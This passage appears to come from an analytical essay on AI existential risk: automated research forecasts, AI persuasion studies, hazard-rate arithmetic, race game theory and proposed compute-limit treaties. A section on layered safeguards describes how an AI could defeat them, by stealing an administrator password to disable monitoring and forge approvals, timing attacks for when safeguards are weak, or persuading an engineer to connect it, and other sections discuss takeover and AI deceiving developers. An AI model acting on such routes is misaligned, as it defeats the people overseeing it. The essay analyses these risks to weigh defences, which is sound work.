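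### Forecasts of automated research

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution alone made this progress 1.7 times as fast. They work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated.

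This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 also takes much more than making workers 1.7 times as productive, since progress depends on computing as well as labour.

Their main forecast is about when AI will become a *superhuman AI researcher*. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

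They reached the first forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments to run) gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending trends in automation and in staff's self-reported productivity gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

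These methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source, and METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration were only a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned of possible errors in the modelling.

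The forecasts have changed quickly as well. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. The group's predictions in *AI 2027* have been fairly accurate, but they tended to expect faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75%.

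Even a large acceleration today doesn't show that *s* will stay above *d*. AI may be speeding up the parts of research that are easiest to automate, and progress could then stall on the rest. Or AI could become good at the rest too, as it did at freelance work. The evidence from 2026 makes automated AI research within a few years a serious possibility and weakens Thorstad's objection that the case rests on too little evidence, but it doesn't yet show that an explosion would follow.

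### Does intelligence bring power?

A superintelligence would have to turn its abilities into control over people and machines, and persuasion is one of the most direct ways to do this. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So AI can be better than the best people at a skill that brings power without being far above people at everything.

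*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, describes a November experiment with a very different result. A chatbot secretly argued against 3,160 people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had changed opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21 points.

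Together, these studies suggest that secretly manipulating large numbers of people is harder than many takeover stories assume. But an open conversation can clearly change minds, and a takeover may not require changing many. If an AI system needed one of 500 engineers to connect it to the internet, it could focus on whoever was easiest to persuade. Neither study tested whether AI can get people to betray an employer or break the law, which is much harder than getting them to donate money.

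Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society, but more slowly than its capabilities improve, because people and organisations take time to change. AI might discover drugs much faster, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. They believe many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly treat superintelligence as so powerful that such obstacles no longer matter.

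Their argument is most convincing for uses of AI that depend on people's cooperation. A drug company has to wait for a regulator, but an AI system trying to seize power wouldn't seek approval. The system would still need electricity, chips and machines, and slow adoption would leave fewer of these under its control. Slow institutions could also hurt defenders. For example, a government might take two years to pass a rule against something AI learned to do in two months. This is one reason Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, instead of just relying on institutions being slow.

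### When a far stronger AI would spare people

An AI system that could overpower everyone might still gain more by leaving people alive and productive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) accepts most of the usual assumptions about takeover. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing about human welfare and wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own. If governments can credibly punish theft, the system buys the zinc, so the interesting cases are those in which the system is too strong to punish.

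If several superintelligences control different areas, people can leave the area controlled by the greediest one. A system that robs everybody then loses its future supply of zinc, so it may take less from people to keep them there.

If a single superintelligence rules everywhere, people can't leave, but it still has a reason to restrain itself. Suppose that taking everything yields 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, because people no longer have much reason or ability to produce. Taxing them yields 40 units every year. If the system values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the tax is worth 40 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 400 units in total. Taking everything is worth 100 + 90 = 190, so the system chooses the tax. Thompson's general condition is

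*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is the yield from taking everything in the first year, *s* the yield in later years, *T* the yearly tax and *δ* the value of next year's income relative to this year's. (This *s* has nothing to do with the speed-up in the earlier formula.) With these numbers, the tax wins if *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a system that could last indefinitely to be patient enough.

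In his bleakest case, a superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing only enough to survive, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the system wants them to produce more zinc, it has to pay in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI system that people can't punish or escape.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the AI system wants what people produce. Suppose it could clear people off their land and use the land for machines that yielded 60 units a year. That is more than the 40 it would collect in tax, and a more patient system would have an even stronger reason to do it. Thompson replies that the system might leave mundane work to people because its own time was more valuable. But people need land, food and energy, and their work might be worth less than the resources they use. Horses could still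 pull ploughs after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But such a system would need nothing from people, so it is hard to see what they could offer it.

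Humanity could also be spared and still suffer an existential catastrophe. Thompson extends his argument to slavery, reasoning that a patient superintelligence would give its slaves food, health care and education because healthy, educated people produce more. If that slavery lasted forever, humanity would be permanently disempowered. His model gives good reason not to assume that takeover leads straight to extinction, especially while AI still depends on human labour, but much less reason to hope that people would keep control.

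The model also complicates the proposal to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals. Carlsmith and Grace regard systems with such goals as less likely to seek power, but Thompson warns that if one became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to preserve people's ability to produce. Short-term goals could therefore make a takeover less likely but its consequences worse.

### How large an advantage the argument needs

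AI's intellectual power is limited, but Yampolskiy can accept this and keep most of his argument. Chess programs obey the laws of physics and can't examine every possible game, yet no human champion can beat the best of them in an even match. Similarly, an AI system would need only a large enough advantage over the people trying to control it. The known physical limits are far too high to rule out such an advantage.

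The advantage could also be narrower than "superintelligence" suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can lose control of AI that doesn't surpass them in every field if they deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. They describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and stop it. An AI system that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at research might create such a gap. Epoch's finding that no model could do its employees' jobs is therefore only partly reassuring.

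Replacing "unlimited" with "large enough" makes the argument harder to complete. If intelligence had no limit and could overcome any obstacle, every safeguard would fail and nobody would need to examine them one by one. A limited system might fail against some safeguards. For example, a chess champion who starts with enough extra pieces will beat the best program, and experiments can show how many pieces that takes. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain has to show that AI's advantage would be large enough to overcome the particular defences people could build, including those that use other AI systems.

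People can reduce an AI system's advantage by limiting which networks, laboratories and weapons it can reach, requiring proofs that a simple program can check, and keeping human workers in jobs that the system would need to control. These measures would work best before AI systems could replace the workers and run the factories, so how much time people have depends partly on whether AI self-improvement speeds up or slows down.

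## Does a small risk become a certainty over time?

Whether a small yearly risk of catastrophe eventually becomes a certainty depends on how the risk changes over time. Yampolskiy argues that avoiding catastrophe requires people never to make a fatal mistake. If the yearly risk stays the same, even a safeguard that almost never fails seems bound to fail eventually.

### How yearly risks add up

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Call it *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second, and so on. People survive the first year with probability 1 − *h*₁. If they do, they survive the second with probability 1 − *h*₂. The chance of surviving *n* years is therefore

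*S* = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. Over longer periods, the chance of catastrophe approaches 100%.

Now suppose the annual risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth every year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. However many years we include, these risks never add up to more than 10% (0.01 ÷ 0.1), so the chance of surviving forever is about 90%.

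| Hazard rate | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, then 1/3 of 1%, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| Either 2% every year or zero, with equal probability | 57% | 50% | 50% |

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks, added up over the whole future, come to a finite total. A hazard rate that falls towards zero can still fall too slowly to meet this condition, as the third row shows. But in that example the chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ years to drop to one half, so an eventual certainty may not matter in practice.

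The last row describes someone who thinks an AI system is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Their estimate for the first year is 1%, the same as in the top row, but it would be a mistake to apply that 1% to every later year. A harmless system stays harmless, so the chance of survival never falls below one half. Each year without a catastrophe is also some evidence that the system is harmless, though not much if a dangerous system would wait for a good opportunity.

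### The perpetual safety machine

Avoiding catastrophe forever is a very demanding standard. Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* points out that a billion years contains ten million centuries, so almost any constant risk per century makes a catastrophe nearly certain. Humanity would need a risk of no more than about one in 14 million per century to have an even chance of lasting a billion years.

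A world without AI might not meet that standard either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. At exactly that rate, humanity would have an even chance of dying out within about 600,000 years. An argument that relies only on unlimited time therefore applies to asteroids and volcanoes as well as to AI. To single out AI, Yampolskiy needs to make a claim about how large AI's hazard rate would be.

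His comparison with a perpetual motion machine doesn't do this, because such a machine would break a law of physics and no known law sets a minimum hazard rate for AI. His comparison with software is more informative, because complex programs do keep failing. But the hazard rate depends on both how often safeguards fail and what share of those failures people can't recover from. If a serious failure happened every year and one in 10,000 was irreversible, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be about 1%. Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance amounts to treating every failure as irreversible. Failures that hand control to a superintelligence might be, but people recovered from the failures of 2026.

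In his September interview on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that isolating AI systems from the outside world makes them "safer, not safe" and only buys time. But making them safer can still help a great deal. Cutting a constant yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 90%, and people could use the extra time to reduce the risk further. For his argument to work, Yampolskiy has to explain why they couldn't.

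Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), suggest several reasons why the risk may not fall over time. Most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, which limits how reliable they can become. AI systems also keep getting more powerful, and old safeguards may not work on new systems. AI might help to improve safety, but they expect safety to be ahead of the danger at some times and behind it at others. And if developers ever had a perfectly controlled system, they would be tempted to give up a little control to make it much more powerful.

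Suppose AI is completely safe except for one year in every ten, when a new ability gets ahead of the safeguards and the risk of an existential catastrophe is 5%. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and of surviving a thousand years, less than 1%. So brief lapses can be fatal in the long run even if AI is safe most of the time. But this assumes the lapses never become less dangerous. If each carried half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 90%. The lapses might also stop if AI's abilities eventually levelled off.

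### Passing through danger or living with it

Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which last as long as people remain in a certain situation, from *transition risks*, which come from moving to a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is more time for it to happen. A transition risk doesn't generally grow with time in this way. The same page describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

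If building superintelligence carries a one-time 10% risk and the world is safe afterwards, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. But there may be more than one dangerous transition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which developing technology resembles repeated rounds of Russian roulette. If each new generation of AI carried a 5% risk, the chance of surviving 20 generations would be 36%. Recursive self-improvement could produce many generations quickly, which makes this the strongest version of Yampolskiy's argument.

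In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the roulette comparison, which he attributes to Yampolskiy among others. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die in surgery, but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

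In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises their life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

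Bostrom gets such a high limit partly because this model counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and someone who cares about that should be much less willing to take the risk. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the risk would be too high to accept if Yampolskiy's figure of more than 99% were right. With a 1% chance of success, the expected gain is 14 years, less than the 40 years people would give up.

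Bostrom and Yampolskiy disagree largely about whether waiting would help. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is usually to delay superintelligence by less than ten years while safety research reduces the risk. Never building it is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly lowers it, and Yampolskiy believes both conditions hold.

Bostrom also mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of acting too soon. Suppose other threats have a 0.2% chance of ending humanity each year, while superintelligence has a 20% chance of doing so if people build it now. Safety research cuts the remaining risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, which far outweighs the extra 0.2% risk. People should keep waiting until another year of research would remove no more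 risk than the wait adds, which takes a little over 20 years with these numbers.

The surgery comparison assumes one operation, after which the patient recovers. Bostrom admits that superintelligence may arrive through many small steps instead of one launch, though he expects the same trade-offs to apply. It would then matter whether the later steps became safer. An aligned superintelligence might help make them safer, but a misaligned one could prevent people from making any more choices.

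### Would the dangerous period end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technology powerful enough to destroy them. Some learn to limit its use and become safe, while others perish. If humanity is in such a period, it could face a high risk today and still have a long future.

Thorstad examines this idea in *High risk, low reward*. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving, while the second has almost none. A time of perils therefore has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. He thinks nobody has given a good enough reason to expect both. Technology will keep getting more powerful, so if it made the present dangerous, it might make the future even more dangerous.

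One proposed reason the risk might fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and considers whether people might unite and act in the interests of everyone instead of one country. A country with 5% of the world's population would then act for 20 times as many people, but India or China, with about 17% each, would act for only about six times as many. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of 20.

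Another proposal is to settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI system able to take over the Earth.

He takes an economic argument more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model blamed the danger on consumption, when most of it comes from technology. In the 2024 model, technology itself raises the hazard rate, and society can lower it by using the technology more cautiously. The hazard rate is proportional to

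*A*^α × *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the fraction of its potential output that society chooses to consume. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology becomes four times as productive and society cuts that fraction to 40% of its earlier level, consumption still rises by 60%, while the hazard rate falls by 36%. Repeating this would eventually make the world very safe.

This answers Thorstad's objection about consumption, but not his doubt that societies would choose so sensibly. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their conclusions. They also describe a case in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while technology grows more dangerous. The total risk is finite if technology advances slowly, but if technology speeds up and safety doesn't,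 the total becomes infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving forever. AI could produce this result if it sped up the development of more capable AI but not safety research.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting one entity in charge of managing every other risk. This may be the fastest way for the hazard rate to fall, but if that entity never returned control to people, they would be permanently disempowered even though the danger of extinction had passed.

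### Does adding safeguards help?

Developers can lower the hazard rate by combining several safeguards. Suppose a company cuts an AI system off from the internet, monitors it with separate software and requires staff to approve its important actions. If each safeguard fails to stop 10% of dangerous actions, and the failures are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions (10% × 10% × 10%) get past all three.

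But if the system obtained an administrator's password, it might defeat all three safeguards at once by opening the network, switching off the monitor and forging the approvals. If this happened 5% of the time, all three would fail together about that often, or 50 times as often as in the first calculation. A fourth safeguard that relied on the same password would hardly help.

An intelligent adversary can look for causes like this, and it can also choose when to act. Suppose each of three safeguards is weak on a random one day in ten, perhaps because staff are busy or an update has broken the monitor. A system that misbehaves on a random day has a 0.1% chance of finding all three weak. A system that can see when the safeguards are weak can time its attack for a day when all three are. Even though the weaknesses are still independent of each other, it has about a two in three chance of getting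 such a day within three years.

Safeguards can still be independent. Waiting works only if the system can observe the safeguards and remember its plan, and developers can restrict both. A stolen password can't get the system onto a network if the cable is missing, although the system could persuade someone to plug one in. The best set of safeguards is therefore one where defeating each requires a different ability.

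Failed attempts can also expose the AI system making them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure gives people a 50% chance of noticing and permanently removing the system. Its overall chance of success is then only about 0.2%, however many times it tries. Detection offers much less protection if the developers respond by training a similar system and running the same risk again, and none if the system is capable enough to succeed on its first attempt.

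### Four ways to survive

The idea of layered safeguards also gives a way to estimate p(doom). Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways that humanity might survive:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
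- *Oversight*: some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. The table shows the probability that different people might give each one, assuming the ones above it have failed. To get the bottom row, Cappelen and colleagues subtract each figure from 100% and multiply the results.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
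|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's p(doom) is more than 6,000 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens must also think that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working if neither does, or their p(doom) will be above 5%.

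Each figure in this method is estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed, so the method doesn't require the layers to be independent. But people may find it hard to adjust their figures enough. If alignment has failed because AI systems learned to deceive their developers, oversight is probably less likely to work too. Someone who still gives oversight the 50% chance they gave it before learning of the deception is likely to underestimate the risk.

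The method also assumes that the list of ways to survive is complete. Adding a fifth, with a 50% chance of working after the others fail, would halve every figure in the bottom row. Soares complained that Carlsmith's estimate was too low because it multiplied so many steps, and a pessimist could say the same of these figures.

Cappelen and colleagues also define "doom" in an unusual way. They include a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI has political control but leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives. If AI kept that control forever, people would be permanently disempowered, so the figures could understate the risk of existential catastrophe when the term covers permanent disempowerment.

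They consider a period of a few thousand years. A 50% chance that oversight lasts 3,000 years implies an average risk of failure of about 0.02% a year in the scenarios that depend on it. So low a rate would be impressive for any human institution, which is the best reason to take their pessimism about oversight seriously. That pessimism matters much less if alignment makes constant oversight unnecessary.

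### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that some safety work could be harmful. In its analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk to improve her grip when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

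The argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious safety failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse the result is likely to be. The third is that safety work delays that first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. If all four are true, people shouldn't do the safety work.

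The premise that failure is certain has the same weakness as the perpetual safety machine, because the hazard rate might fall fast enough that failure never becomes certain. But the argument can work without that premise. Suppose that without safety work, an early failure would kill a million people and persuade everyone to stop developing AI. With safety work, AI would become powerful enough for a failure to kill a billion. Judged by expected deaths alone, the safety work would be worthwhile only if it kept the chance of the larger failure below 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to become that reliable, because protecting people takes precision that causing damage doesn't.

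The death toll would be limited to a million only if people really did stop. If they repaired the system and carried on, the larger failure would still follow the early one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the town the first target, so the first attack is larger, but it still saves 2,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues reply that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. So the argument against safety work depends on small disasters making large ones less likely, which Soares doubted and Carlsmith thought more plausible.

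The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of safety work. The climber's chalk is harmful because it only takes her higher. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, since they would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she slipped. A monitoring tool could act like chalk if it led a company to release a much more powerful model. A rule against training that model until the company can control its present one would keep the climber closer to the ground.

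## Historical and political evidence: can superintelligence be left unbuilt?

A rule against training a more powerful model protects people only if nobody else trains one. People who think superintelligence is inevitable argue that somebody always will, usually because of competition, above all between the United States and China. Game theory can show when competition makes development inevitable.

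### Why two countries might race

Suppose two equally capable countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. A country that wins the race safely gets 100 points and the loser gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it is sure to win, but has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. If both race, each wins half the time, and haste raises the risk of losing control to 25%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% for the risk from racing; the other numbers are invented. The table shows one country's average result, depending on how many points it would lose if either country lost control.

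| What the country and its rival do | Loses 0 | Loses 200 | Loses 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 85 | 55 | 10 |
| Both race | 37.5 | −12.5 | −87.5 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | −30 | −75 |

In the first column, losing control is no worse than losing the race. Each country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 37.5 instead of the 60 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a similar table for the view it criticises.

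Inspections can change the result. Suppose a country that cheats on an agreement wins 85 if nobody notices, but ends up in an open race worth 37.5 if its rival finds out in time. Cheating is then worth less than 60 on average if the chance of detection is above about 53%.

Fear of a shared disaster can also change it. In the middle column, a country prefers to do whatever its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will. If losing control meant losing 300 points instead of 200, 27% would be enough, so governments that fear the technology more need less trust in each other. In the last column, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because a second racer mostly makes disaster more likely.

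Roussel and colleagues find the same three situations in a more detailed model, plus a fourth in which the leading country pauses while the one behind races to overtake it. They also find that countries race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. The events of 2026 could therefore push governments toward racing, because AI's progress makes superintelligence look more achievable, or away from it, because the escapes from testing make losing control look more likely.

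Katzke and Futerman argue that the main reason to race for superintelligence is also a reason not to. In their view, a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, for instance by making a rival's nuclear weapons useless. But then the rival has good reason to attack the data centres before the system is finished, and a developer that lost control of the system would be in as much danger as its enemies. Yampolskiy made a simpler version of this argument on the podcast The Great Simplification, saying that neither the Chinese Communist Party nor an American president would stay in power after building something more capable than all of humanity, so leaders who want to keep power shouldn't build it.

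These arguments describe what well-informed governments would do. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control still falls in the first column. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

Risk that builds up slowly is also easy to accept. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who always cut corners earn 68 points each if they escape disaster, while players who never do earn 59. If the total risk of disaster is above about 13%, both players do better by being cautious, but cutting corners still earns more points in any single round. Competition therefore makes superintelligence more likely but not inevitable, and the outcome depends heavily on what governments believe and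 what they can check.

### Three attempts at restraint

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they left out underground tests and went on to carry out hundreds. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests never took legal effect, yet from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons.

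Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons also worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Under a treaty signed in 1968, most countries agreed not to build them and to accept inspections. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built a bomb.

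The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly encouraging, because enemies agreed to limit a weapon they both valued. Bombs also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make in secret, just as advanced AI needs specialised chips. But the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and humanity survived when four more countries acquired them. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a ban that failed to stop four countries would be useless.

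The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned a whole class of weapons, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

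The Soviet case is a serious warning against any AI treaty that relies on promises, because a data centre can run a chatbot or train a more dangerous model, just as a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. Training at the largest scale has so far needed thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for more easily than a few fermentation tanks. But an enormous Soviet workforce kept its work secret for most of two decades, so inspectors could miss a much smaller AI project.

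Scientists have sometimes held back from risky research without a treaty. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and biologists had begun work that could lead to bacteria built from the mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been pursuing this goal, warned that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. As with superintelligence, a single release might be impossible to undo, and the scientists acted on a theoretical argument before any accident. But they gave up very little, because mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and no company's income depended on them, while AI companies already earn billions.

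In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) cite the biological weapons treaty and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as partial precedents for halting AI. They acknowledge that the technologies in such cases often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful until the point where people need to stop. People have sometimes held back from building what they could, but this gives little reason to expect restraint over something as valuable as AI unless countries can check on each other.

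### What a halt would require

Barnett and Scher of MIRI describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI everywhere) and later use it to halt development, possibly for decades. In the second, the United States runs a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else. In the third, governments mostly leave companies alone. In the fourth, great powers keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The table gives their ratings of the risks. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a global dictatorship.

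| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who made these ratings, favour a halt, and they rated one that succeeds. They call a halt difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", since people would still have to decide how to develop AI afterwards. They ask governments to build the off switch now, even without agreement on when to use it. The sabotage scenario stays stable only while each country can see its rival's projects clearly and stop them quickly, and a project that needed fewer chips would be harder to see.

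Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would offer other countries access to AI for permitted uses and put pressure on those that refused to join.

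The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for anything above 10²². Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and a hidden cluster of 1,600 would take about a week.

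Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have major downsides. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and some governments could abuse their new powers. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these downsides. They also accept that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist.

### Can governments control AI by limiting computing power?

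Limits on computing power are attractive because inspectors can count chips, but they work only if dangerous models need a lot of computing. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt that they do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he said most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

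Some laws start at 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that this threshold can miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help the richest companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

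The news is less damaging to MIRI's treaty, whose limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the news "really bad" for agreements based on computing power. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶, and that what matters is how much computing power the truly dangerous abilities require.

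Over a longer period, the problem is hard to avoid. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient algorithms, and use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Enforcing it would be much harder than counting chips, because researchers can come up with ideas anywhere.

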